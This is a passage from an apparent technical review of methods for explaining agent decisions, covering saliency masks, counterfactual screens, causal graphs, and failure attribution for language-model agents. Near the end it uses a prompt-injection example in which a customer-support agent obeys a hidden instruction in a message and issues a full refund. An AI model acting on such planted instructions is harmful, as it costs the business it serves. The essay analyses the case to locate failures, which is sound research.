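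The paper's treatment of Minesweeper is a better example to follow. The outcome values for two unopened squares that hid mines were negative, which suggested that these squares raised the agent's chance of opening them. The paper then checked this interpretation against the behaviour values for opening each square, which supported it. But the check used the same method, so it would share any error in how SVERL treats missing features.

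A useful study would ask people to predict, with and without the Shapley values, what the agent will do after a change to its observation. The road signs would be a good first case because the vehicle will not react to a new distance, but people who learn that the distance received half of the credit will probably expect it to.

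## Why this action and not another, with VisionMask and counterfactual image generators

People who ask why an agent moved right often want to know why it didn't take a particular alternative, such as moving left or staying put. These contrastive questions can have different answers. Suppose the ball in the paddle game is a little to the right of the paddle, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.48 to moving right, 0.45 to staying put and 0.07 to moving left. The ball's position explains why the agent didn't move left, but its choice not to stay put may depend on how fast the ball is falling.

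SSINet and TSCI are trained to find the part of the screen that preserves the agent's output, so they give the same mask whether the viewer asks why the agent moved right instead of left or why it moved right instead of staying put. The mask also mixes what favoured moving right with what favoured staying put. FastSVERL is better suited to contrasts because it gives separate Shapley values for each action. Subtracting the values for left from those for right shows how much each feature contributed to the difference between the agent's outputs for the two actions.

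### A mask for every action

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a network called VisionMask to draw a separate mask for each action the agent could take. In training, they use each mask to make two pictures. One keeps what the mask selects and fills the rest with the game's background, and the other fills the selected part and keeps the rest. They then run the agent on all the pictures.

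Let $z_{ij}$ be the agent's raw score for action $j$ when it receives only what mask $i$ selects, and let $a$ be the action it chose on the full screen. Up to a constant factor, the main loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{aj}}}\;-\;\ln\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}} .$$

The first term is low when the mask for the chosen action makes the agent prefer that action to the others. The second term is low when the chosen action scores higher under its own mask than under the other masks. Suppose the agent chose right, and right scores 2 under its own mask, 1 under the mask for staying put and −1 under the mask for left. The second term is then 0.35. If all three masks showed the ball and right scored 2 under each, the term would be 1.10. Training therefore discourages VisionMask from showing the same evidence for every action.

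Two further loss terms require that the part of the screen each mask hides give the agent no preference between actions, and that each mask cover a set share of the screen.

When the agent moved right, this loss doesn't require the mask for left to make the agent move left. Zuo and colleagues left that requirement out on purpose, to concentrate on the chosen action. VisionMask therefore learns what favours left only from screens where the agent did move left, and has to generalise from those. The loss terms also conflict. If the ball is the reason for moving right, the mask for left should leave it out, but the agent is also supposed to be indifferent to whatever is hidden, and it isn't indifferent to the ball. The published accuracy tests cover only the mask for the chosen action, so we don't know how good the other masks are, although contrastive questions depend on them.

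Training passes gradients through the fixed agent, which requires access to its weights. The finished network needs only the screen and the action. Zuo and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because it works with any agent that receives images, but each trained network explains only one agent.

### Six games, and no timings

The tests cover *Super Mario Bros*, three Atari games, the 3D shooter *VizDoom* and a motorway simulator, with about 10,000 to 20,000 recorded screens for each. The first measure below is how often the agent chooses the same action on the masked screen. The second is the insertion score for the agent's original action, as in the tests of AHA. The earlier trained method is a mask network that Stalder and colleagues designed for image classifiers. The per-input column shows the best score among four methods, including LIME and SARFA. All figures are percentages.

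| Environment | Same action: VisionMask | Earlier trained method | Best per-input | Insertion: VisionMask | Earlier trained method | Best per-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros* | 95.9 | 92.2 | 80.5 | 67.6 | 49.0 | 38.0 |
| *Enduro* | 98.7 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 41.2 | 33.1 | 39.1 |
| *Seaquest* | 99.6 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 34.3 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 98.7 | 97.6 | 92.6 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 45.7 |
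| *VizDoom* | 87.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| Motorway | 98.1 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 25.8 | 24.4 | 25.6 |

VisionMask scores best in every comparison, but the first test is close to its training objective. That test is also unfair to methods such as SARFA, whose maps score the effect of disturbing each region and were not designed as masks to lay over a picture. The insertion test is fairer because it uses only the order of the pixels. On that test, VisionMask's lead ranges from very large in *Super Mario Bros* to negligible in *VizDoom* and the motorway simulator. The paper does not report how much the results vary between training runs.

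We also can't tell how much the contrast between actions contributes, because Zuo and colleagues removed several components in turn but kept the contrastive loss in every version they tested. The fill-in value does matter. In *Super Mario Bros*, filling with black instead of the background colour lowered the insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7, a drop nearly as large as VisionMask's lead over the earlier trained method.

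Training VisionMask for ten passes through the *Super Mario Bros* data took 0.68 hours. Zuo and colleagues don't report the time per explanation for any method, so we don't know how many explanations it takes to make up for the training time. If a per-input map took one second longer than a pass through VisionMask, it would take about 2,450 explanations. The real difference could be much smaller, because VisionMask uses DeepLabv3, a large network for marking out regions of photographs, while game-playing agents are often small. Running such an agent a few hundred times for a perturbation map may not take longer than one pass through VisionMask.

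Zuo and colleagues also erased objects that the masks highlighted and ran the agent again. When they erased a piranha plant, Mario jumped right instead of moving left. In another scene, erasing a brick wall changed the action, but erasing the ground behind Mario did not. I find these tests more convincing than the masks, because each changes one part of the screen and measures the response. But they are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the masks' predictions failed. Erasing objects also can't show what the agent would do if an object were somewhere else or a new one appeared.

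### Redrawing the screen

A counterfactual image generator redraws the screen so that the agent should choose a different action, changing as little as possible. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from *Pacman* in which the agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. It does take that path on a version of the screen without the nearby ghost, which suggests it was avoiding the ghost.

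*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits this line of work with the first method for generating counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents.

The system's encoder compresses the screen to 16 numbers. A second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make this as hard as possible. A generator then rebuilds the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Because the numbers reveal little about the action, the generator has to use the probabilities to rebuild whatever on the screen is related to the action. Giving it different probabilities should therefore produce a screen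 that suits a different action.

Simply setting the probability of left to 1 can produce unrealistic pictures, because the agent's real outputs rarely look like that. Olson and colleagues therefore train another network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, to compress the values in one of the agent's last layers. To explain a new screen $s$, gradient descent searches the compressed space for the point $z$ that minimises

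$$\|z-E_w(A(s))\|^2+\ln\!\big(1-\pi(D_w(z),a')\big).$$

Here $A(s)$ stands for the agent's internal values, $E_w$ compresses them, $D_w$ expands them again, and $\pi(\cdot,a')$ is the probability of the requested action $a'$. The first term keeps the point close to the original, and the second makes the requested action more likely. The agent's final layer turns the result into action probabilities for the generator.

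Only the drawing step is learned in advance here. Each new picture still requires a search, the agent's internal values, and gradients through its last layer. Training also does not check whether the agent would choose the requested action when shown the final picture.

In GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues remove the search by treating the problem as image translation, like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. They group recorded screens by the action the agent chose, then train StarGAN, an existing translation network, to move a screen from one group to another. A discriminator learns to distinguish real screens from generated ones and to predict the agent's action. The generator learns to produce screens that the discriminator classifies as real and assigns to the requested action. It must also translate each generated screen back to the original, which discourages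 unnecessary changes.

Training takes 200,000 batches of 16 screens but needs only recorded screens and actions, so a log of the agent's play can be enough. Huber and colleagues have the agent make a random move 20 per cent of the time to reach more varied screens. They leave those moves out of the data, delete duplicates and balance the number of examples for each action. Without these steps, the success rate for one agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

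The drawback of using only a log is that the discriminator takes the place of the agent. The discriminator learns to predict actions from real screens, so the generator may produce changes that alter the discriminator's prediction without altering the agent's action.

### How often the new picture works

Huber and colleagues tested both generators by running five agents on the redrawn screens. Three played *Pacman* with different reward functions. The other two came from Olson and colleagues' work on *Space Invaders*, and one of them could not see its own ship.

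| Agent | Requested action, GANterfactual-RL | Requested action, Olson's method | Pixel values unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Pixel values unchanged, Olson's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacman*, standard reward | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| *Pacman*, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| *Pacman*, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| *Space Invaders*, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
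| *Space Invaders*, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

GANterfactual-RL is clearly better than the older method. It's also faster, with a single pass that takes about 0.01 seconds, while the older method's average ranges from 0.02 to 6.2 seconds. Still, GANterfactual-RL fails on 30 to 54 per cent of the pictures. If the tests requested each action equally often, pictures unrelated to the request would succeed 20 per cent of the time in *Pacman*, which has five actions, and 17 per cent in *Space Invaders*, which has six. Four of the older method's five scores are about that low.

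One weakness of the test is that it removes motion from the agent's input. The agents receive four frames at once, but the generators draw only one, so Huber and colleagues feed the agent four copies of it. In the paddle game, this would hide the ball's direction, and the agent might act differently even if the generator had changed nothing. Running the agent on four copies of the original frame would show how much of the effect comes from copying.

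Anyone who can query the agent can at least find and discard the failed pictures by running the agent once on each picture. This check isn't possible if only a log remains.

### One new action, two possible reasons

Even a successful counterfactual image may not reveal the cause of a decision, because it can change more than one thing. Olson and colleagues show an example from *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine shoots at fish. In the redrawn image, where the agent is supposed to stop shooting, the submarine is no longer quite in line with a fish on the left. It has also already fired a torpedo, and the game allows only one on screen at a time. Either change would be a good reason not to shoot, so the image doesn't show which one mattered to the agent.

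Suppose the agent does not fire when shown the new picture. The table shows what four different agents would do when shown each of the two pictures and two mixtures of them.

| Screen | Alignment matters | Torpedo matters | Either change is enough | Both changes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: aligned, no torpedo | shoot | shoot | shoot | shoot |
| Misaligned, no torpedo | hold | shoot | hold | shoot |
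| Aligned, torpedo in flight | shoot | hold | hold | shoot |
| Redrawn: misaligned, torpedo in flight | hold | hold | hold | hold |

All four agents behave identically on the original and the redrawn screen, so the generated explanation fits each of them. They differ in the two middle rows, which take only two more runs of the agent to test. Someone first has to make the mixed screens by editing the game's state or the picture by hand.

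A better generator wouldn't necessarily solve this. In the paddle game, the lamp always lights on the side where the ball is. A generator that redraws the screen for a left move has to move the lamp along with the ball, because a screen with the two on opposite sides never occurs in play and the discriminator would reject it. So the more faithfully a generator reproduces the game, the less it can change one of two things that always occur together without changing the other.

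Olson and colleagues also report that small objects, such as shots in *Space Invaders*, occasionally disappear from the generated images, which they say could matter in a game like *Pong*. If the ball vanished from a generated frame, a viewer couldn't tell whether its removal was part of the counterfactual or an error.

### Searching for the smallest change

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids the problem of many simultaneous changes by searching for the smallest change that makes the agent act differently. It describes a state as a short list of factors and tries every one-step change, such as moving an object by one cell, then every two-step change, and so on until the agent's action changes. The search needs no training, only queries to the agent, and its result is exact for the chosen factors.

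One test uses Taxi, a game on a 5-by-5 grid with 500 states. The factors are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. In one state the taxi is in the same cell as a waiting passenger, and the trained agent picks the passenger up. Moving the taxi by one cell or the passenger to another stop changes the action, but switching to either of two other destinations does not. Each change involves a single factor, so if the action changes, that factor is the cause.

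STACHE also returns the connected set of states around the original in which the action stays the same. This set contains three states for the pickup and 125 for a state in which the trained agent drives south towards a passenger. A small set can mean either that the action is right only in very specific circumstances or that the agent's choice is fragile. In MiniGrid, another grid game, Elashkin and Grumberg found a set of only two states where the agent was simply moving forward, and they interpret this as fragility.

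The user decides what counts as a small change. In Taxi, moving the taxi two cells counts as two steps, but moving the passenger across the whole grid counts as one. The method also needs discrete factors, and the search takes longer when the agent's action stays the same across many states. To use it on the paddle agent, someone would have to describe each screen by the positions of the ball, the paddle and the lamp, and be able to draw every combination of those positions.

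Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) directly compare a trained generator with search in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. Their agent moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated sharing scheme and receives 38 numbers as input, such as bike counts and shortages. They adapted GANterfactual-RL to these numbers and compared it on 100 states with three versions of RACCER, which searches for sequences of actions that lead to a state where the agent would act differently. The standard version and RACCER-Advance search forward from the current state, while RACCER-Rewind searches for a different past.

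| Method | Training | Seconds per explanation | Break-even for the generator | Features changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 50,000 seconds | under 0.001 | | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | none | 191.2 | 262 | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 34.8 | 1,436 | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 70.7 | 708 | 59% | 100% |

We calculated the break-even column ourselves. Gajcin and colleagues also describe the training time as around 16 hours, which would raise those figures by about 15 per cent. The generator soon saves more time than its training took, but 18 per cent of its results break basic rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it can hold. RACCER's results are always plausible because the simulator produces them, but it needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

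This study doesn't test contrastive explanations, because any different action counted as a success. Moving five bikes instead of six would be enough.

The generator changes about 26 of the 38 features on average, which makes the *Seaquest* problem much worse. Testing every combination of 26 changes would take about 67 million runs of the agent. It is more practical to undo the changes one at a time, leaving each one undone if the agent still takes the new action. One sweep takes 26 runs and usually leaves a much shorter list. If either of two changes is enough, the sweep keeps only one of them, so a second sweep in the opposite order is sensible. This method would require querying the agent but not the simulator.

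RACCER has a similar problem, since even its standard version changes about 12 features. Running the simulation forward alters many things that may be unrelated to the agent's decision.

### What people learned from the explanations

Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine screens with VisionMask's masks and asked whether each mask was reasonable and matched their own understanding. More than 89 per cent of the responses were positive. The participants saw no masks from other methods and didn't have to predict anything, so the study measures approval and gives little support to the paper's claim that the masks help people calibrate their trust in an agent.

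Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who were not experts in machine learning to watch the normal and flawed *Space Invaders* agents play and identify the flawed one. The participants then studied 20 explanations and tried again. Half the participants saw generated pictures, while the other half saw the most similar recorded screen on which the agent had acted differently.

| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | Named the exact flaw afterwards |
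|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Similar recorded screens | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

The generated pictures helped a great deal, even though Huber and colleagues later found that only 17 or 18 per cent of the pictures from this method produced the requested action. Participants could spot the flaw even when a picture didn't produce that action, because the generator never moved the ship in any of the flawed agent's pictures. Olson and colleagues also used a setting that made the changes more visible for the flawed agent, which may have made the two agents easier to tell apart, but that alone wouldn't explain why so many people named the ship.

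In a harder task, Huber and colleagues asked participants to work out which objects mattered most to each of the three *Pacman* agents, for a maximum of three points. The average score was 0.80 for the 30 people without counterfactuals, 1.18 for the 28 who saw pictures from Olson's method, and 1.65 for the 23 who saw pictures from GANterfactual-RL. The GANterfactual-RL group's scores were statistically significantly higher than those of both other groups.

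Each group began with 30 people. Huber and colleagues excluded anyone who gave nonsensical answers, finished unusually quickly or never looked at the counterfactuals. The last rule could not apply to the group without counterfactuals. That group lost nobody, while the GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people, so some of the GANterfactual-RL group's advantage may come from having kept only its more attentive participants.

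The pictures did not make participants more satisfied, and some complained about visual artefacts. They also did not help people choose the right agent for a goal, such as scoring points or surviving. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing the right agent also requires knowing the game well. The agent that avoided ghosts survived about nine times as long as the one with the standard reward, but scored less than half as many points.

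## Learned causal graphs of actions and their consequences

A redrawn screen can show what would have changed an agent's action, but not what the action led to. In a strategy game, for example, a player may build a supply depot in order to produce soldiers several moves later. To explain actions by their consequences, researchers train a separate model called a causal graph, whose arrows show how the game's variables affect one another. They train it once on recorded play, and people can then use it to explain many decisions.

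### Finding the arrows

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn a causal graph without needing an expert to draw it, but they do need a short list of named variables. For Build-Marine, a small game based on StarCraft II, they use the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money and the game time. A single action variable records what the agent builds, if anything. The agent earns one point for each new marine.

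All arrows run from the present state and action to the next state. Let $u$ be the present variables and $v_j$ one variable at the next step. The algorithm draws an arrow from $u_i$ to $v_j$ if $u_i$ still helps to predict $v_j$ when all the other present variables, $u_{-i}$, are known:

$$u_i \to v_j \iff v_j \not\perp u_i \mid u_{-i}.$$

This test uses a sense of causality close to the removal-based one, but applies it to the game instead of the agent's output. Accounting for the other variables removes many misleading correlations. For example, the number of depots rises with time only because the agent keeps building them. Once the current number of depots and the action are known, the time doesn't help predict the next number, so the graph has no arrow from time to depots. When Yu and colleagues skipped this test and let a neural network weigh all the variables, it gave time a weight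 of 0.78 in determining the number of depots.

A network then learns to predict each variable from its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Different actions involve different causes, so the network also gives each parent $i$ an influence weight that depends on the action $a$:

$$\alpha_i(a)=\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q(a))}{1+\sum_l \exp(k_l\cdot q(a))}.$$

Here $k_i$ is a learned vector for variable $i$, and the network computes $q(a)$ from the action. The 1 in the denominator reserves a share of the weight for the action itself. If the action is building barracks and the exponentials are 6 for money, 2 for depots and 1 for existing barracks, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.15, the explanation includes only money and depots.

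Yu and colleagues tested their method on an artificial task with known causes and many misleading correlations. The method identified the dependencies under each action with 99.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.0 per cent for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0 per cent for using the weights alone.

### From supply depots to six marines

To explain an action, the algorithm lines up one copy of the graph for each time step and keeps every path from the starting state to a reward. At the first step, it leaves out variables the action cannot affect. The later steps can come from a recording or from a simulation that combines the learned model with the agent's policy.

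In the paper's main example, the agent builds supply depots and the chain runs as follows.

| Time | Buildings and units | Money |
|---|---|---|
| At once | depots rise from 7 to 11 | falls from 505 to 330 |
| After 2 steps | barracks rise from 1 to 3 | rises from 330 to 465 |
| After 3 steps | barracks rise from 3 to 6 | falls to 430 |
| After 4 steps | marines rise from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6 | |

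For the third row, the paper prints a decrease "from 330 to 430", but the first number should presumably be 465. In a shorter version of the explanation, which keeps only the end of the chain, the agent builds depots because this eventually raises the number of marines from 0 to 6.

Yu and colleagues take the chain to mean that the agent builds depots to unlock barracks and to provide supplies for marines. But barracks require only one depot, and the agent already had seven, so the four new ones cannot have unlocked anything. They may have made room for more marines, depending on how much of the existing supply the workers were using. The method does not account for this because its influence weights depend on the action and not on the state, so depots get the same weight as a cause of barracks whether the agent has one or seven.

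A better test is to replace the action with building nothing, simulate the same four steps and count the marines. If six still appear, the depots did not cause them. Yu and colleagues define this kind of contrastive explanation but don't work one out for the example.

Even a correct chain describes what the action led to, which may not be why the agent chose it. The method could produce the same chain for an agent that built depots on a fixed schedule, regardless of marines. Yu and colleagues argue that their explanations are more faithful to the agent's intention when the same model also helps to train the agent, as it did in Build-Marine. The argument is weak, because the finished policy does not use the model when it acts. For LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, they instead learned a graph for an already trained agent from 150,000 recorded steps.

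### CausalXRL: one graph for the game, another for the moment

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) point out in *CausalXRL* that attaching arrows to single actions is of little use when a player commands many units at once. Their graphs instead connect quantities chosen by experts. In MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, these are the numbers of each type of unit on each side.

For every ordered pair of variables, CausalXRL fits a model that predicts the change in one variable from the other and all the remaining ones. The model, BART, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and estimates the uncertainty in its predictions. CausalXRL then compares the predictions for a high and a low value of the supposed cause, with everything else held fixed. By default, the low value of a numerical variable is its average and the high value is one standard deviation above it. The global graph includes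 an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimated effects across the recordings have the same sign.

A local graph shows the fitted models applied to one moment of play, with a number on each arrow. In one MicroRTS position, more barracks led to more ranged units, and more ranged units led to fewer enemy heavy units. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a promising strategy for the agent. The agent later built a ranged unit that destroyed a heavy one.

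They evaluated the method on recordings of 200 episodes by trained agents. They first tested how well the local graph predicted the agent's action. They then compared the time taken to build the global graph with the time taken by PC and FCI, two standard algorithms that use conditional-independence tests.

| Game | Variables | Accuracy: linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Seconds: PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
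|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

CausalXRL predicts the agent's actions best in three games, but an ordinary decision tree beats it on CartPole. The gains may come from BART rather than the graph, since BART sums many trees, which usually predicts better than a single tree. Running BART on all the state variables without a graph would settle this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The test also leaves out every case in which the action has no parents in the graph. The predictors use some variables that the graph doesn't count as causes, so their accuracy doesn't show that the parents alone are enough to predict the action.

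The speed advantage is real, but even the slowest algorithm takes less than half a minute. Zhang and colleagues also criticise test-based methods because the number of tests can grow very quickly with the number of variables. This is true of PC in the worst case, but Yu and colleagues' method needs only one test for each possible arrow.

The graph is undesirably sensitive to the choice of cutoff. In a MicroRTS example, raising the required interval from 90 to 95 per cent removed five arrows, including the one from enemy barracks to enemy heavy units, even though heavy units can come only from barracks under the game's rules. At 99 per cent, the arrows between the agent's own heavy and ranged units also disappeared, although Zhang and colleagues had used a trade-off between these units to explain the agent's strategy.

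A study with eight experienced strategy-game players is more encouraging. They answered questions about what would happen next in a game. They got 8 out of 8 right with local graphs, and 4 out of 8 without the graphs but with SHAP values and access to earlier states. Zhang and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory, but it at least tests prediction, which the VisionMask study does not.

### Can one policy's recordings reveal causes?

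Yu and colleagues prove that their test finds the same arrows whichever policy produced the data, but the proof assumes that the present variables contain everything relevant to the next step and that the next values are independent of one another given the present ones. It also assumes "causal faithfulness", which means that a causal link always produces a statistical dependence. This is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation.

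A policy without randomness can break this last assumption. Suppose the paddle agent always moves towards the ball, and the recorded variables are the ball's side, the paddle's position and the action. To test whether the action affects the paddle's next position, the algorithm holds the ball's side fixed. The action then never varies, so it adds no information and the algorithm draws no arrow from it to the paddle's next position. The test for the ball's side fails in the same way, because the ball's side never varies once the action is fixed. The resulting graph shows neither variable affecting the paddle's next position, even though the action moves the paddle every time. If the agent sometimes moves the other way at random, the algorithm can find the correct arrow. Yu and colleagues added noise to the LunarLander policy when they collected their data.

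*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that causes normally cancel out in control systems, although researchers often defend causal faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation is rare. In one simulation, a controller holds a quantity steady against a random disturbance. The controller's output has a correlation of 0.002 with the quantity, which it directly affects, and −0.999 with the disturbance, to which it has no direct link. Many trained agents are controllers of this kind, including one that keeps a spacecraft level. Recording the disturbance would help, but the action is almost a fixed function of it, as with the paddle agent.

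If a policy never takes an action, the recordings cannot show what the action does. In Build-Marine, Yu and colleagues found no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that provide it. They attribute this to the agent building too few workers during training. In LunarLander, they found no arrow from any variable to the one for whether the craft was resting, and they conclude that resting was not an important consideration for the agent. That doesn't follow, because the missing arrow may only reflect a lack of data, and the game rewards the agent for coming to rest.

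A successful policy can also hide a cause by always responding to it correctly. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze in which a coloured signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so it always reaches the right goal. In recordings of this agent, the reward at the goal never depends on the signal, so a learned graph would have no arrow between them. The agents in the experiment had learned to rely on their location instead of remembering the signal, so their performance dropped when ice pushed them onto the other path.

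Simulating an alternative action does not solve the problem, because the simulator learned from the same recordings. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which are networks that predict the next state from the present state and an action. When they replaced the recorded actions with others, the predictions changed less in situations where the recorded behaviour was most uniform. In such situations, a model can predict fairly well by assuming the usual action and ignoring the one it receives. If the agent usually moved right, someone who asks what would have happened if it had moved left might get the result of moving right.

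CausalXRL has the same difficulty with missing actions and also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both a cause and its effect. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by saying they include all the relevant state variables. This is doubtful for MicroRTS, because their graphs include the number of units but not their positions. Suppose the agent builds ranged units when the enemy is close, and close enemies die sooner because every defender can reach them. The graph might then show ranged units causing deaths that were due to the distance. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that several models of a decision problem can fit the same observations but imply different best decisions.

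Deliberately changing the agent's actions provides better evidence. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to each action while a trained agent plays. They then learn a single summary variable that best accounts for the shifts' effect on the total reward. Because the shifts are random, no hidden variable can influence both them and the reward. However, small shifts reveal little about actions far from the agent's usual ones, and the method requires running the agent in its environment, which may be risky for a robot.

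### A surrogate for behaviour

Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates for the trained policy's behaviour. They intend the graphs to match what the agent does in the recorded episodes, not to recover its internal reasoning or neural computations.

As with FastSVERL, recordings alone are not enough to tell whether a paddle agent follows the ball or the lamp. A graph may predict every action correctly and still show the wrong cause.

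The same problem affects systems that learn by copying experts. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that giving such a system more information can make it perform worse, because it may treat something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. Their remedy is to let the system act in the environment or query the expert. Querying could also distinguish the two paddle agents, but it would not show how either network computes its move.

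### When the agent changes

The graph that Yu and colleagues learn describes the game, and they use the agent's policy only to simulate later steps. If a new agent plays the same game, they can keep the graph and simulate with the new policy. They can also change the reward, which the user supplies separately. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly treats several tasks as having the same dynamics but different rewards.

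Reusing the old graph to explain a new agent works only if the old recordings cover what the new agent does. A new Build-Marine agent might build workers to earn money for marines, but the old graph has no arrow from workers to money, so the explanation would leave out the main reason for building workers.

Nam and colleagues show, though, that a model can handle combinations missing from the recordings if it has learned each mechanism correctly and the recordings cover the inputs that matter to that mechanism. If the paddle's next position depends only on its present position and the move, the model needs examples of those two together, but not with every position of the ball. A bounce is harder because it may depend on the ball's speed, the ball's angle and the paddle's position together.

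Their experiments show a similar difference. They trained models on one task and tested them on others with the same physics but different goals. When the models received the true state instead of pictures, planning worked as well as before or better on tasks that involved only free movement. On tasks that required contact with objects, planning got worse, and prediction errors often grew ten- to a thousandfold.

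CausalXRL's graphs are less likely to remain accurate for a new agent because their arrows reflect both the rules of the game and the players' choices. More barracks lead to more light units partly because barracks can produce them and partly because this agent chooses to. An agent that built only ranged units would need a different graph, and so might the same agent against a different opponent. Reweighting the old recordings, as FastSVERL does, cannot add actions that were never recorded. Rebuilding the global graph took half a second or less in the published tests, so recording new episodes probably takes most of the time.

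## Language-model agents, by replaying each run or training an explainer

Unlike a game-playing agent, a language-model agent leaves a record that people can read. At each step, the model reads the record so far and either writes reasoning or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a payment system. The tool's reply is added to the record. When a run ends badly, the developer usually wants to know which step to fix.

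*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Its mistake is the decision to refund the order, one step before the refund call that does the damage.

### Rerunning from one step

Causal Agent Replay (CAR) looks for the step responsible for a run's bad outcome by replaying the run from a chosen step. It keeps everything before that step, has the same model redo it, and lets the agent continue from there. Because the model's choices are partly random, CAR repeats this many times and measures the fraction of runs that still end badly. The step's effect is 1 minus that fraction, since the original run counts as bad with probability 1. CAR can also force a particular action, change a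 tool's output, edit the record or switch to another model.

Suppose the refund agent follows the hidden instruction 40 per cent of the time, and always issues the refund once it has decided to.

| Step redone | Reruns that end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 0.6 |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 0.6 |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

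The look-up was harmless, but it has a large effect because redoing it also redoes the decision that follows. Shah therefore takes the cause to be the last step whose effect has a confidence interval entirely above zero, which in this example is the decision.

The rule is sensible, but its result can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent decides against the refund 5 per cent of the time when it is about to issue it, so the call has an effect of 0.05. With 20 reruns, there is a 36 per cent chance that all end in a refund and CAR misses the effect. With 1,000 reruns, CAR would almost certainly detect the effect and identify the call as the cause.

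Redoing steps also reveals nothing about an agent that follows the instruction every time, because every rerun ends the same way. For that agent, the developer would have to edit the message and check whether the agent still issues the refund.

### Two steps that fail together

Some failures require two mistakes, and single-step effects describe these failures badly. CAR therefore also estimates Shapley values for steps instead of features. It keeps some steps at their original actions and lets the agent redo the others.

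Shah tested this on an artificial three-step process that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The true total effect is 0.91, which implies that each of those two steps goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when redone, since $1-0.3^2=0.91$.

| Steps kept at their original, bad actions | Chance of a bad ending |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Keeping either step adds 0.21 if the other is redone and 0.70 if the other is kept, so each step's Shapley value should be the average, 0.455. CAR's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and near zero for the irrelevant step, and they summed to 0.909. The single-step effects would be 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than the true total. The last-step rule would identify only the later step.

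The estimator works, but the result may not be what a developer needs. In the refund example, keeping the refund call produces a refund even when the agent redoes its decision and chooses not to give one, so the decision and the call get 0.3 each. Shah calls blaming the call a category error, yet the paper's own Shapley method would give it half the blame. The problem comes from a run in which the agent refuses a refund and then issues it, which is as unnatural as a masked screen.

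The published validation uses only artificial processes, so it doesn't show how often CAR finds the right step in real failures.

### A repair as evidence of a cause

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a step in a failed run whose replacement turns the failure into a success. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step, and the later steps are recomputed after each correction. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to a correct result. CausalFlow keeps the successful correction closest to the original wording.

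Across four benchmarks, CausalFlow turned 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent) into what Bonagiri and colleagues call validated repairs. However, they executed the repaired runs only on the programming benchmark. On the other three, they used a model to predict how each repaired run would end.

| Benchmark | How they checked repairs | CausalFlow | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | prediction | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | 35 of 164 (21.3%) |
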